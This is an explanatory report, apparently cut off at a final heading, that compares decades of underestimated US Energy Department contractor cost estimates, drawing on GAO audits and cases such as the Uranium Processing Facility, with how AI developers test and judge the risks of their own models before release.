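# What the US Energy Department's Contractor Cost Estimates Teach About AI Developers Assessing Their Own Risks

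## How do Energy Department contractors estimate costs, and how do AI developers assess risk?

The US Department of Energy oversees the country's nuclear weapons plants, many of its large physics laboratories and the clean-up of radioactive waste from the Cold War. Companies, universities and consortia run the sites under contract and do most of the work. When a site needs a new processing plant or particle accelerator, its contractor usually estimates the cost and then carries out the project. For more than forty years these estimates have usually been too low, sometimes by billions of dollars.

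Companies that develop advanced AI models now similarly assess the dangers of their own models. Before a release, a developer's own staff test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company uses the results to decide what precautions the model needs and whether to release it. Outside experts see part of this work and governments have begun to regulate it, but the judgement is still largely the developer's. How far the department's experience applies to AI depends on the details of both arrangements, and few people know both.

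### The site contract

The department's arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. The government could not specify the work it needed, its cost or its duration, so it gave the University of California an open-ended contract to build atomic bombs, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Transition to Independent Audits of Management and Operating Contractors’ Annual Statements* (2021). *Historical perspective*, a short account of how this arrangement spread, says that the government owned the land, buildings and equipment at what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory, while the university supplied the staff and managers.

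The department now uses management and operating contracts, and a site contractor is any organization that holds one. In fiscal year 2023 the department had 24 of these contracts and committed about $36.7 billion to them. That count comes from *Inspector General’s Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors’ Costs Need Improvement* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and can recommend changes but not order them.

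Under site contracts, the government reimburses all of the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee that is either fixed in advance or dependent on performance. If a builder agrees to put up a warehouse for a fixed $10 million and spends $12 million, the builder loses $2 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government would pay the $12 million. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) notes that this form suits only work that the agency cannot define well enough, or whose cost it cannot estimate accurately enough, for a fixed price; research is the standard example.

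Unusually, a site contractor also draws funds directly from federal accounts as it spends, without first sending an invoice. The department checks the spending afterwards.

### One project, from CD-0 to CD-4

Site contractors write the estimates, and federal officials review and approve them. GAO's *Actions Needed to Develop High-Quality Cost Estimates* (2010) examined four projects and found that the contractors had worked mainly from their own company policies because the department gave them little direction. The department now has fuller rules in *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an order in force since 5 August 2026 that covers projects above roughly $50 million. The order binds a site contractor once the department writes it into the contract. For instance, Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists the order with the date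 18 August 2026.

A project passes through five approval points, which the department calls critical decisions (CD-0 to CD-4). A laboratory might, for example, want a new non-nuclear X-ray facility for studying materials.

At CD-0 the department approves only the need. The sponsoring office in Washington has to show that its laboratories lack a capability they should have, without settling on a particular building. The cost estimate at this stage is a very rough range, such as $400 million to $900 million, and is used mainly to determine who will make the later decisions. An Under Secretary makes them for projects from $300 million up to $1 billion, the Deputy Secretary for larger projects, and a more junior official for smaller ones.

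By CD-1, the project has a conceptual design and a preferred option, and someone other than the contractor that will build the facility must have compared the alternatives. The cost range narrows, perhaps to $500–750 million, and the department's Office of Project Management, which is separate from the offices that sponsor projects, checks the figures itself. The range is still not a commitment, but if its top grows by more than half before CD-2 (here, past $1.125 billion), the department must reconsider the option it chose.

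At CD-2, the range becomes a single figure. The design is now mature enough for the laboratory to price in detail, and the Under Secretary approves a baseline: a cost of $680 million, a completion month and a list of what the finished facility must do. The Department of Energy treats this baseline as its commitment to Congress and measures the project's success against it. Cost growth before CD-2 therefore does not count as an overrun, so the facility is on budget if it opens at $680 million, even if its sponsors first talked of $400 million.

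CD-3 permits construction, after a further look at the cost. CD-4 marks completion, when everyone can finally compare the bill with the baseline.

Part of that $680 million is contingency, money for risks that may or may not occur. Suppose the laboratory's engineers add up the parts and reach $560 million. They then run a computer model of the project many times over, varying prices, delays and mishaps, and count how often the total stays at or below each sum. If half the runs come in at or under $560 million, that figure has a confidence level of 50%. If 80% come in at or under $680 million, a project that wants 80% confidence should add the difference:

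contingency = (cost at the chosen confidence level) − (point estimate) = 680 − 560 = $120 million.

GAO recommended this method in 2010. The 2026 order calls for non-nuclear designs to be mature enough to support a baseline with 70–90% confidence. For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, it requires at least 90% of the design to be complete before CD-2. Contingency is in the project's budget but not in the contract, and federal officials control it.

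An 80% confidence level means a one-in-five chance of going over budget, provided the model is right. Suppose the X-ray facility consists of two halves, and the cost of each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 million. If the two costs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(100² + 100²), or about $141 million, and $120 million of contingency gives 80% confidence. If the two costs always rise and fall together by the same amount, the standard deviation is $200 million and the same contingency gives about 73%. All four projects in GAO's 2010 sample had left out such links between activities. GAO concluded that their stated confidence levels, between 80% and 95%, were probably too high.

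Federal officials normally approve projects, but the department may now give that authority to the site contractor for projects below $300 million and for some larger low-risk ones. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, of July 2026, counted 20 projects at nine laboratories for which the department's Office of Science had already given the laboratory director, a contractor employee, the power to approve critical decisions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, did not plan to do the same. Its lawyers had advised that the approving role involves government functions that it cannot delegate to outsiders.

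### Four checks that are easy to confuse

An incurred-cost audit examines money already spent. Each year a site contractor files a statement of its spending and certifies that the costs were allowable, reasonable, and for the department's work. The audit checks whether the government should have paid these charges, but not whether the contractor forecast them accurately. If the X-ray facility ended up costing $900 million, and every charge was for real work at a reasonable price, the auditors would have nothing to report, even though the project had missed its baseline by $220 million.

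In an independent cost review, reviewers from outside the project check whether the project team's own estimate is sound before approval. They read the laboratory's supporting documents, interview its staff and concentrate on the items that are expensive or risky. For example, they might spend days on the magnets and not review the car park at all.

In an independent cost estimate, people with no stake in the project's approval use the same technical information the laboratory used to estimate the cost of the whole facility from scratch, so that the two totals are comparable. If they arrive at $790 million, somebody has to explain the $110 million difference between their figure and the baseline. GAO ranks the independent estimate as more rigorous than a cost review, which doesn't produce a separate total.

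Annual appropriations acts have required independent estimates at CD-2 and CD-3 since 2011, and GAO says the legal threshold is $100 million. The 2026 order gives the threshold as $100 million in its tables of requirements but $300 million in its list of the Office of Project Management's duties. Our imaginary X-ray facility would need an independent estimate under either threshold.

In a performance audit, GAO mainly assesses whether the department manages an activity well by recognised standards, and what it should change. The 2010 report is typical. GAO compared the methods behind four estimates with the practices in its own cost-estimating guide, identified what was missing and made six recommendations. It did not estimate what any of the four projects should cost.

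### One model, from first test to system card

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing models and responding when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. The frameworks differ, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual process as having two stages, both carried out by the developer's internal teams. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so this is the companies' own description.

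A developer with a newly trained model first tests what the model can do. For biological weapons, the team might ask specialists which steps most people who try to make one fail at, and then write questions about the laboratory procedures at those steps. For hacking, it might give the model "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools, further training or more computing time. A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed with a search engine and fifty attempts. The developer's team chooses the tests and decides when it has put enough effort into elicitation.

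Suppose the model answers 70% of the laboratory questions correctly and practising biologists average 60%. The team now has to compare this result with a capability threshold, the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds are often described in words, for example that a model could substantially help a person with little training to produce a biological weapon, and no test score translates directly into such a description. The questions may measure the ability that matters, or they may just measure good general knowledge of microbiology, a possibility that the Frontier Model Forum raises. The developer's own staff have to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and in this example they conclude that it has.

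The second stage concerns safeguards. Engineers train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous answers and set up monitoring to catch users who keep trying. Testers then attack these defences as a malicious user might. If they get through, the engineers fix the weakness and the testers try again. Finally, the developer must judge how much harm the model could still do with its safeguards in place, and whether that remaining risk is acceptable. Two models with the same capabilities may call for different decisions if one is for a few vetted biologists and the other is for anyone who can pay.

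The company's leadership then decides whether to release the model, normally with advice from its safety staff. With the release, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The company writes the card itself and, subject to legal requirements, decides how much to include. Outside readers have few other sources for a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", one of the Forum's examples.

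Third parties can take part at either stage. They may repeat or examine the developer's tests, use their own methods, or supply knowledge the developer lacks, which matters most when the subject is highly specialised or classified. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessment as a complement to the internal process, not a replacement for it. It says developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, based on what they expect to be most informative.

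In both systems, the party that wants approval also produces the main evidence for it. The laboratory that hopes to build the X-ray facility writes the estimate that goes to the Under Secretary, and the developer that hopes to release the model runs the tests and interprets the results. The developer also approves its own release. Self-approval is still the exception at the Energy Department, though laboratory directors may now approve 20 projects themselves.

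## How large was the underestimation, and how long has it lasted?

Since at least 1980, most of the Energy Department's large projects have cost more than originally estimated, often by a quarter or more. Nobody has kept a continuous record of the overruns. In the mid-1990s, GAO found that the department had no full cost history of its biggest projects, so it pieced one together from budget requests, internal documents and officials' answers. Later audits covered different projects, selected them in different ways and sometimes measured overruns from different starting points. It is therefore easier to establish that the estimates were too low than by how much.

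### Eighty projects, 1980 to 1996

GAO's *Department of Energy* (1996) has the widest count. It covers 80 projects that the department ran between 1980 and 1996 and considered critical to its missions, including weapons plants, particle accelerators and experimental coal plants. The department had spent or planned to spend more than $65 billion on them. By June 1996, it had completed 15 and 34 were under way. The department or Congress had cancelled the other 31, after the government had spent more than $10 billion on them.

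GAO could find both an original estimate and a final or current one for only 35 of the 49 surviving projects. Eight were at or below the original estimate, and 27 were above it, by more than 70% on average. Of the 22 projects still under way that had usable figures, 17 were above their original estimates. GAO checked that the data looked reasonable but did not verify them.

The completed projects are the most informative, because construction was over and their costs had largely settled. GAO's lists give both figures for 14 of them (with the 22 continuing projects, that makes one more than GAO's own total of 35). Ten cost more than the original estimate and four cost less, but the overruns were much larger than the savings. The biggest saving was 9%, on a laser facility, while five projects overran by more than 90%. One of these, a plant for handling tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear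 weapons, went from $125 million to $409 million. In all, the ten overspent by $1.87 billion and the four saved about $0.10 billion. For the whole group:

cost growth = (final costs − original estimates) ÷ original estimates = (7.98 − 6.21) ÷ 6.21 ≈ 29%.

This is well below 70% because GAO's average leaves out every project that met its estimate. A single oil storage programme, which finished slightly under its $2.5 billion estimate, also makes up 40% of the original total. One of the four savings is doubtful, because the department declared the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, operational in 1991 at $27 million below its estimate, but the plant had still not received any waste five years later.

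The 35 projects don't include any that were cancelled, which probably makes the record look better than it was, because some cancelled projects had very poor estimates. The estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, rose from $5.9 billion in 1990 to $8.25 billion a year later. In May 1993 GAO warned that the cost would pass $11 billion, and Congress stopped the project that October. The Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee had an original estimate of about $700 million, but the government had spent $1.6 billion on it by the time it was cancelled in 1983. Many other cancellations had little to do with cost. For example, the department gave up a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio because demand for the fuel had fallen.

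### No visible improvement by 2008

In 1994 the department began to reform its contracts by increasing competition and tying more of the contractors' fees to results. GAO's *Contract Reform* (2002) compared the projects under way in 1996 with those under way in 2001 to see whether performance had improved. In 1996, 7 of 25 projects (28%) had more than doubled their original cost estimates, compared with 6 of 16 (38%) in 2001.

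The rise means little because the numbers are so small. Two fewer doublings would have brought the 2001 share down to 25%. The groups also differ, since GAO counted projects above $100 million in 1996 but only those above $200 million in 2001, and it dropped nine clean-up projects from the earlier group because they had no complete estimates. GAO warned that the projects might not be representative. The comparison is too weak to show that estimates got worse, but it gives no sign of improvement after seven years of reform.

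Two later audits looked at construction and clean-up separately. In March 2007 GAO reported on 12 major construction projects with total costs of about $27 billion. It found that costs had grown on eight of them, by between $79 million and $7.9 billion each and nearly $14 billion in total, so one project accounted for more than half of the increase. In September 2008 GAO examined ten clean-up projects, most of which were expected to cost more than $1 billion in the near term. Costs had grown on nine, and the department estimated that it would need $25 billion to $42 billion more than it had first planned, a range that GAO repeated in its 2010 report on cost estimating.

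### The record in 2026

By June 2025, NNSA had 16 projects of at least $100 million with approved baselines. Their combined overrun was $4.8 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), up from $2.1 billion in the 2023 assessment. Ten of the 16 were over their cost baselines, nine of them by more than 20%, and none was under. The other six were on budget, but NNSA was already revising the baselines of three, and the remaining three had received theirs too recently for anyone to judge.

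Two buildings, both part of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, account for $3.8 billion of the total overrun, or almost 80%. Without them, the overrun falls to $1.0 billion on baselines of $8.3 billion, or 12%. That 12% includes six projects whose figures had not yet changed. The other eight had grown from $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion, or by 31%, so overruns are common even outside the two buildings.

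The comparison with 2023 is also imperfect because five projects had finished and left the group, and three new ones had joined. The cumulative delay, which rose from 9 years to 30, needs even more care because GAO adds up the delays of projects that run at the same time. The two uranium buildings each add about six years to the total, though this is really a single six-year delay.

NNSA's largest cost increase is for the Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility in South Carolina, which will make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In June 2021, the top of its preliminary cost range was $10.65 billion. GAO noted in July 2026 that NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 put the possible cost at as much as $25 billion. (GAO's February report gives the old range as $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. NNSA has restructured the project twice since 2021, which may explain the difference.)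 The plant has no baseline yet, so the increase of roughly $14 billion doesn't count as an overrun and isn't included in the $4.8 billion. It is about three times the combined overrun of the 16 projects that do have baselines.

The estimate for a lithium plant in Tennessee has similarly risen from $0.87–1.5 billion to possibly more than $6 billion. Officials blamed this partly on an inadequate conceptual design and flawed early assumptions. At Savannah River, some of the extra money will pay for a better plant, because NNSA added space for future work and changed the design so that a single breakdown would be less likely to stop production.

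Clean-up estimates grew too. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that since 2022 they had risen by more than $2 billion for the most expensive projects and by about $75 billion for continuing operations, such as treating waste and contaminated soil. Most of both increases came from Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, where estimates rose by $1.7 billion for the waste treatment plant and by $68 billion for work on the underground waste tanks. Estimates for the other ten operations that GAO could compare rose by a net 7%, though the one for Savannah River's liquid waste programme fell by $7.5 billion.

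The $75 billion may not be recent growth. Officials told GAO that they already knew about the increases and had reported them to Congress, but the headquarters data GAO used in 2022 did not include them. GAO itself was concerned about whether the data were complete and accurate.

| Date of data | Projects counted | Measured against | Number that grew | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
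| 1980–1996 | 35 completed or continuing projects | Original estimate | 27 | Above 70% on average for the 27 |
| 1996 | 25 continuing projects | Original estimate | 7 more than doubled | No total |
| 2001 | 16 continuing projects | Original estimate | 6 more than doubled | No total |
| 2007 | 12 construction projects | Original estimate | 8 | Nearly $14 billion |
| 2008 | 10 clean-up projects | Original estimate | 9 | $25–42 billion |
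| June 2025 | 16 NNSA projects | First approved baseline | 10 | $4.8 billion (34%) |
| August 2025 | 12 clean-up projects | Estimate in 2022 | 4, including one expected increase | About $2 billion |
| November 2024 | 13 clean-up operations | Estimate in 2022 | 9 | About $75 billion |

### When is a project over budget?

In 1996 the department did not dispute that the costs of many of its projects had grown, but it objected to the word "overrun", which it thought unfairly suggested carelessness or mismanagement. GAO replied that it used the word to mean only an increase above the original estimate. It said that some increases had been beyond the department's control, while others should have been controlled. It also pointed out that the department had given Congress each original estimate as the total cost of completing the project.

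GAO's definition is the right one for judging whether estimates are accurate, but it cannot show who was at fault, because estimates also change when the job changes. The estimate for cleaning up sites used in the early atomic programme rose from $706 million to $2.5 billion, partly because legislation added sites. Scope changes can also produce apparent savings. The estimate for a fire protection project fell from $321 million to $160 million because the department planned to do less work. A current estimate may also omit part of the job. The $18.5 billion estimate for Hanford's waste treatment plant excludes building the section for the most radioactive waste, which officials told GAO could cost up to $14 billion more.

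The size of the overrun also depends heavily on which estimate counts as the original. In 1996 the department expected to spend $4.3 billion on studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. This was 34% more than its 1985 estimate of $3.2 billion, which GAO used as the original. Department officials instead used a 1992 estimate of $6.3 billion, which put the project 32% under budget.

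A new baseline can also hide an overrun. GAO's 2022 report gave an estimate of $288 million for a ventilation system at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. The department raised the estimate to $494 million later that year and finished the system in March 2025 for $485 million, which was $9 million under the new estimate but $197 million over the earlier one. GAO measures NNSA's projects against their first baselines, so its measure still included the overrun at the Uranium Processing Facility after the department, by GAO's account, reset the project's cost from $6.5 billion to $10.35 billion in December 2024. In 2010, clean-up baselines covered only about the next five years of work, so they left out cost growth in later years.

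Estimates for future work include expected inflation, so a delay raises the total even if the job stays the same. At 2.5% inflation, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 billion × 1.025¹⁰ = $1.28 billion in ten years. The expected completion of Hanford's tank work slipped by ten years between GAO's last two reports, to 2079, so some of the $68 billion increase is probably inflation added by the delay. For the same reason, the dollar totals in the table can't meaningfully be added together. Percentages are easier to compare across decades, though they also include any inflation that the estimators failed to foresee.

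GAO's samples probably contain too many troubled projects, because GAO usually selects projects that are large now, and some of them are large only because they overran. For example, the minimum for the 2001 group was $200 million, and a storage project for spent nuclear fuel in Idaho qualified only because it had grown from an initial estimate of $124 million to $273 million.

Counting unfinished projects may also exaggerate the problem. An estimate normally includes contingency money until the project clearly will not need it, so savings tend to show up late. For instance, the demolition of the main process building at West Valley, New York, was estimated at $206 million but finished in June 2025 at $164 million.

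### Are the estimates biased?

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors tend to fall on one side, whatever the reason. If the department's estimates had been as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of at least 27 out of 35 being too low would be about 1 in 1,000. The real odds are less extreme, because projects share contractors and budget cuts and because the samples favour projects that have grown. But estimates that are supposed to include contingency should be too low less than half the time. If all 35 had included enough contingency for 80% confidence, only about seven projects should have exceeded their estimates.

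Honest estimators could produce this pattern if they reported the most likely cost of each project. Mishaps can double a plant's cost, but good luck rarely halves it, so the average cost is higher than the most likely cost. This would explain some of the bias, but a department that budgets with such figures will still run short of money.

The evidence of underestimation is strongest for NNSA. None of its 16 projects was below its cost baseline in June 2025, and the most expensive plant had more than doubled in cost before it had a baseline. In September 2025 GAO also found that 7 of 14 NNSA construction projects had passed 125% of their original cost baselines, the point at which the law requires a notice to Congress. NNSA had not sent the notice for five of the seven.

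Clean-up estimates have also usually been too low, as the increases at nine of ten projects in 2008 suggest, but poor data and changes in project scope make it hard to measure by how much. Recent results are more mixed, with some estimates falling and those for several projects staying the same.

The Office of Science does not have the same record of underestimation, at least since the 2000s. Its older projects include the Super Collider and an accelerator in Virginia that cost nearly twice its estimate, but GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008) found that the office had kept most of the projects GAO reviewed within budget and on schedule. In 2009 GAO narrowed the department's entry on its list of high-risk government programmes to NNSA and the clean-up office.

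## Why were the estimates too low?

Auditors and officials have blamed the department's low estimates on poor methods, on incentives that favour a low figure, and on events outside the contractor's control. More than one cause can apply to the same project, but the remedy depends on which matters most. Training estimators achieves little if they already know the realistic figure and have reasons not to report it, and supervising contractors more closely does little to help when costs rise because Congress pays late.

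### Four estimates under examination

In 2010 GAO reviewed the estimates for four projects: the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a $912 million X-ray facility in New York; the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee; a clean-up at the same Tennessee site; and the Salt Waste Processing Facility in South Carolina. GAO assessed whether each estimate was credible, well documented, accurate and comprehensive. None fully met any of these standards.

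None of the four teams did a proper sensitivity analysis, in which estimators change one assumption at a time to see which affects the total most. The light source team tried one but didn't test changes to the design. At the Uranium Processing Facility, where the design was not yet final, managers could not tell the approving officials how the cost would vary with the building's floor area.

The estimates also left out some costs. The light source was to have 58 beamlines, the channels that carry X-rays to the experiments, but its estimate covered only six because the project team expected other agencies to pay for the rest. GAO calculated that the other 52 would add $400–500 million, about half the approved cost. None of the three construction estimates covered the whole life of the facility, including running it and taking it down. Such omissions hide the government's full commitment, but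 they can't explain an overrun against the baseline, because the final construction bill leaves out the same items.

Unfunded contingency is more directly harmful. The clean-up estimate included more than $50 million of contingency, but the department's clean-up office had not committed to fund any of it. Without that money, the project had only a 50% chance of finishing its near-term work within budget. The office generally asked Congress for contingency money only after a problem occurred. According to GAO, new money can take many months to arrive, and costs tend to grow in the meantime.

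Most of the figures also had little connection to what earlier projects had cost. Historical costs supported only 12% of the light source estimate, and the rest came from experts' judgement, suppliers' quotes and catalogue prices. The department had no database of past costs. The uranium team couldn't use the costs of a comparable building next door because they were proprietary. The team compared its estimate with other projects' estimates, not their actual costs. It also counted the building's pipes and fittings before anyone had designed the building.

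GAO did not test whether these faults had made the estimates too low. The light source estimate had most of the faults, yet Brookhaven National Laboratory finished the facility in 2015 within its $912 million budget. A badly made estimate can still turn out right, especially if managers have enough contingency and keep the job small.

The department has written fuller rules since 2010, but contractors' own policies remained a concern. According to Inkstick's *How Much Does US Nuclear Construction Really Cost*, GAO later recommended that NNSA make sure its site contractors' policies include best practices for cost estimating. GAO had found no evidence that the agency's regular risk assessments covered whether contractors followed them.

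### Twenty linked activities

All four teams' risk models treated linked activities as unrelated. The same mistake reduced 80% confidence to 73% for the X-ray facility split into two halves, and the error grows with the number of activities.

Suppose a project has 20 activities, each of which costs $50 million on average with a standard deviation of $15 million. The average total is $1,000 million. If the activities are unrelated, a bad surprise in one will often meet a good surprise in another, and the standard deviation of the total is only 15 × √20, or about $67 million. If the total follows a bell curve, the project has 95% confidence at

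1,000 + 1.645 × 67 ≈ $1,110 million.

Now suppose that any two activities have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always rise and fall together. A shortage of welders, for instance, could make many activities more expensive at once. The 20 activities form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair now adds to the spread:

standard deviation = √(20 × 15² + 380 × 0.5 × 15²) = √47,250 ≈ $217 million.

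The budget needed for a 95% chance of covering the cost rises to about $1,358 million. Managers who hold $1,110 million believe they have a 95% chance of staying within that sum, but the chance is about 69%. They have set aside $110 million of contingency and need about $358 million.

However, the average cost is $1,000 million in both cases, so ignoring the links makes managers overconfident but doesn't lower their central estimate. If this were the only fault, about 31% of such projects would exceed their budgets. In GAO's 1996 count, 27 of 35 projects (77%) exceeded their original estimates, so something else must also have lowered the estimates.

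### The Uranium Processing Facility

Nearly every explanation applies to the department's most expensive recent overrun, the Uranium Processing Facility. NNSA began planning the facility in 2004 to replace four old buildings at its Y-12 site in Tennessee, where workers process enriched uranium for weapons and naval reactors. The oldest, Building 9212, dates from 1945. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) gives the first preliminary estimate as $1.1 billion for a single plant.

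By 2007 the estimated cost range was $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion. The contractor's risk analysis had given 95% confidence that the cost would not exceed $2.3 billion, but the experts who reviewed the project expected it to cost significantly more. NNSA's headquarters therefore added an allowance of more than $1 billion for risks that the contractor had left out of its model, such as rising material prices, slow decisions and late funding. A senior official told GAO that the agency did not want to exceed the top of its range later. Officials described the added risks in a short memo but never ran them through the model, so nobody knew what confidence level the $3.5 billion had. NNSA also did not intend to put the allowance in the project's budget.

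The low estimate of $1.4 billion was worse than the high estimate of $3.5 billion, and GAO called it misleading. Unlike the high estimate, it excluded a tunnel for moving dangerous materials, and the project's own risk analysis showed no chance of building the facility for $1.4 billion.

In 2010, before removing anything from the project, NNSA raised the range to $4.2–6.5 billion. Even the bottom of the new range was more than 80% above the contractor's 95% figure. After an estimate by the US Army Corps of Engineers cast doubt on this range, NNSA took laboratory work, weapon assembly and metal machining out of the project in June 2012 but kept the range the same. Two months later, NNSA found that the equipment would not fit in the building and that raising the roof would cost another $540 million. It blamed the contractor for mismanaging its subcontractors' work.

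A different contractor took over the site in 2014, and NNSA replaced the single plant with a group of separate buildings. In March 2018 the Deputy Secretary approved a baseline of $6.5 billion and completion in December 2025, with a stated confidence level of 85%. In December 2024 the department reset the baseline to $10.35 billion and completion in January 2032.

| Date | Estimate | Stated confidence | Work covered |
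|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $1.1 billion | Not stated | Replacement of four buildings |
| 2007 | $1.4–3.5 billion | 95% at $2.3 billion, unknown at the top | Replacement of four buildings |
| 2010 | $4.2–6.5 billion | Not stated | Replacement of four buildings |
| June 2012 | $4.2–6.5 billion | Not stated | Mainly the work of Building 9212 |
| March 2018 | $6.5 billion | 85% | Mainly the work of Building 9212 |
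| December 2024 | $10.35 billion | 70% | Mainly the work of Building 9212 |

The estimate rose from $2.3 billion to $10.35 billion, or about 350%, but the two figures are for different facilities. The later one covers less, because NNSA now plans to keep the other three old buildings running until 2040 or beyond. Growth for the same scope would probably be even larger, although adjusting for 17 years of inflation would reduce it. The fair comparison is from 2018 to 2024, when the scope stayed the same and the estimate rose by $3.85 billion, or 59%. That increase excludes about $463 million that the site contractor expects to need to keep Building 9212 safe until 2035.

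Managers learned of the problem late. By April 2021, more than four years before the planned completion, the contractor had used $367 million of its $412 million management reserve, the part of the budget that covers the contractor's own risks. Using the reserve made the gap between planned and actual costs look smaller. In 2020 project officials also moved unfinished tasks to later dates, and the project then appeared to be on schedule until May 2021. The contractor did not report its forecast cost increases until July 2022, after the department had submitted its budget for the following year.

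In its own analysis, NNSA identified four root causes. The first was poor contractor performance, including about $770 million in extra subcontractor costs, or 20% of the increase. The second was the COVID-19 pandemic, which added $34 million in direct costs. The third was scarce labour and expensive purchases, which added more than $330 million by July 2022. The fourth was a budget shortfall, which arose because the contractor warned NNSA late. The shortfall forced NNSA to take about $200 million from other work.

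The amounts for subcontractors, the pandemic, labour and purchases come to about $1.13 billion, less than a third of the increase. GAO notes that NNSA did not estimate how much each root cause contributed to the overrun. The project's indirect costs, such as training, security and management, grew by $948 million, but some of that may overlap with the other amounts.

Most of the root causes also concern how the contractor carried out the work, not how it estimated the cost. They are still relevant because a baseline with 85% confidence should allow for an ordinary amount of poor performance. Two of the detailed findings directly concern the 2018 estimate. NNSA concluded that planners had overestimated how much workers would get done, and the department's Office of Project Management concluded that the management reserve had been too small from the start.

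The 2024 estimates may again understate the uncertainty. NNSA's proposal gave 50% confidence that the cost would be at most $10.3 billion, and the Office of Project Management's review gave 95% confidence that it would be at most $10.5 billion. Those figures differ by only $200 million, or 2%. Some of this narrowness is reasonable because the contractor had already spent much of the money, so only the remaining cost was uncertain. But NNSA's estimate had risen by at least $1.35 billion in the 14 months before May 2024.

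### Who gains from a low figure?

A low estimate makes a project easier to approve, and many people want their project approved. In 1996 GAO found that many department managers saw themselves as advocates for their projects, which gave them a reason not to raise problems that could lead to cancellation. The department and its contractors kept working on the $5.1 billion uranium enrichment plant in Ohio for three years after learning that demand was falling and that the plant would not recover its costs. GAO attributed this largely to the department's wish to remain the world's main supplier of enriched uranium. In 1989 a new Secretary of Energy complained that employees and contractors had every incentive to finish their projects and none to ask whether the work should continue.

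Contractors lose little if the estimate is wrong, because the department reimburses their costs. It can reduce their fee, but GAO found that contract managers were reluctant to impose penalties and sometimes paid bonuses for poor work. The contractor at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, received more than $26 million in bonuses between 1986 and 1988, while the department's safety staff repeatedly reported serious deficiencies. The department shut the plant in 1989, partly for safety reasons. These bonuses were unrelated to cost estimates, so they show only that pay did not match performance.

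The same problem appeared in subcontracts at the Uranium Processing Facility, where the contractor left rewards for on-time delivery and penalties for late delivery out of key agreements. NNSA has since changed the site contractor's own incentives, but the new ones put more weight on schedule than on cost.

Reimbursement removes the penalty for estimating too low without creating a reward for it. Some incentives favour a high figure. Once a project is secure, the contractor and the federal managers look better if the baseline is generous, because the department measures their success against it. NNSA added its $1 billion allowance to try to avoid a future overrun. If incentives explained everything, we would expect very low estimates early on and generous baselines at CD-2. Savannah River's plutonium plant fits the early pattern, since its cost more than doubled before it had a baseline,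 but the Uranium Processing Facility went 59% over a baseline that the department had considered cautious.

Officials may also use an estimate as a target. NNSA project officials told GAO they had recommended a lower confidence level for the 2024 baseline to challenge the contractor to finish sooner and for less. The Office of Project Management argued for a higher level, because a project that has already had trouble is likely to have more. A tight target may make a contractor work harder, but it is a poor forecast, and Congress needs a forecast to decide how much money to provide.

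### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement?

People with a stake in a project may give a low estimate because they sincerely believe it or because it is useful. Sincere belief in a low estimate can come from optimism bias, the tendency to expect a better outcome than experience justifies. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this bias in planning the planning fallacy. They argued that planners focus on the details of their own case and neglect the results of similar ones. The light source team did this, basing only 12% of its estimate on historical costs, though its estimate held.

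Strategic misrepresentation means that promoters deliberately understate a project's cost because they expect a realistic figure to lose them the project. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl made the best-known case for this explanation in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), a study of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, the average project cost 28% more, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reasoned that honest forecasters would make errors in both directions and learn from them, so lying was the better explanation.

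Their reasoning also counts against optimism bias as an explanation, since it is hard to see why professionals would stay naive for so long. Perhaps they seldom find out how wrong they were. NNSA started planning the Uranium Processing Facility in 2004 and expects it to be fully operational in 2034, when many of the first estimators will have retired. Without a database of past costs, their successors have little to learn from.

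Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad raised another objection in *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects* (2005). They argued that software clients may see overoptimism because they pick the lowest bidder, even if bidders in general are not optimistic.

Oddgeir Osland and Arvid Strand criticized the strategic misrepresentation explanation in 2010, arguing that Flyvbjerg inferred people's motives from the pattern of their errors without enough direct evidence of their intentions. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that his figures exaggerate cost overruns because he measures them from early estimates, made before anyone had settled the scope. Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied that the estimate at the time of the decision is the right starting point because decision makers relied on it. GAO gave a similar reason for measuring the department's overruns from the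 original estimates Congress had received.

Flyvbjerg's critics are right that one-sided errors lasting for decades don't show that anyone lied, though they do show that something is wrong with the estimates. According to GAO, a review that the department's own staff began in late 2007 listed "biased identification and management of risks" among the five main reasons for missed budgets, but didn't specify whether the bias was deliberate.

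### Choosing the lowest estimate

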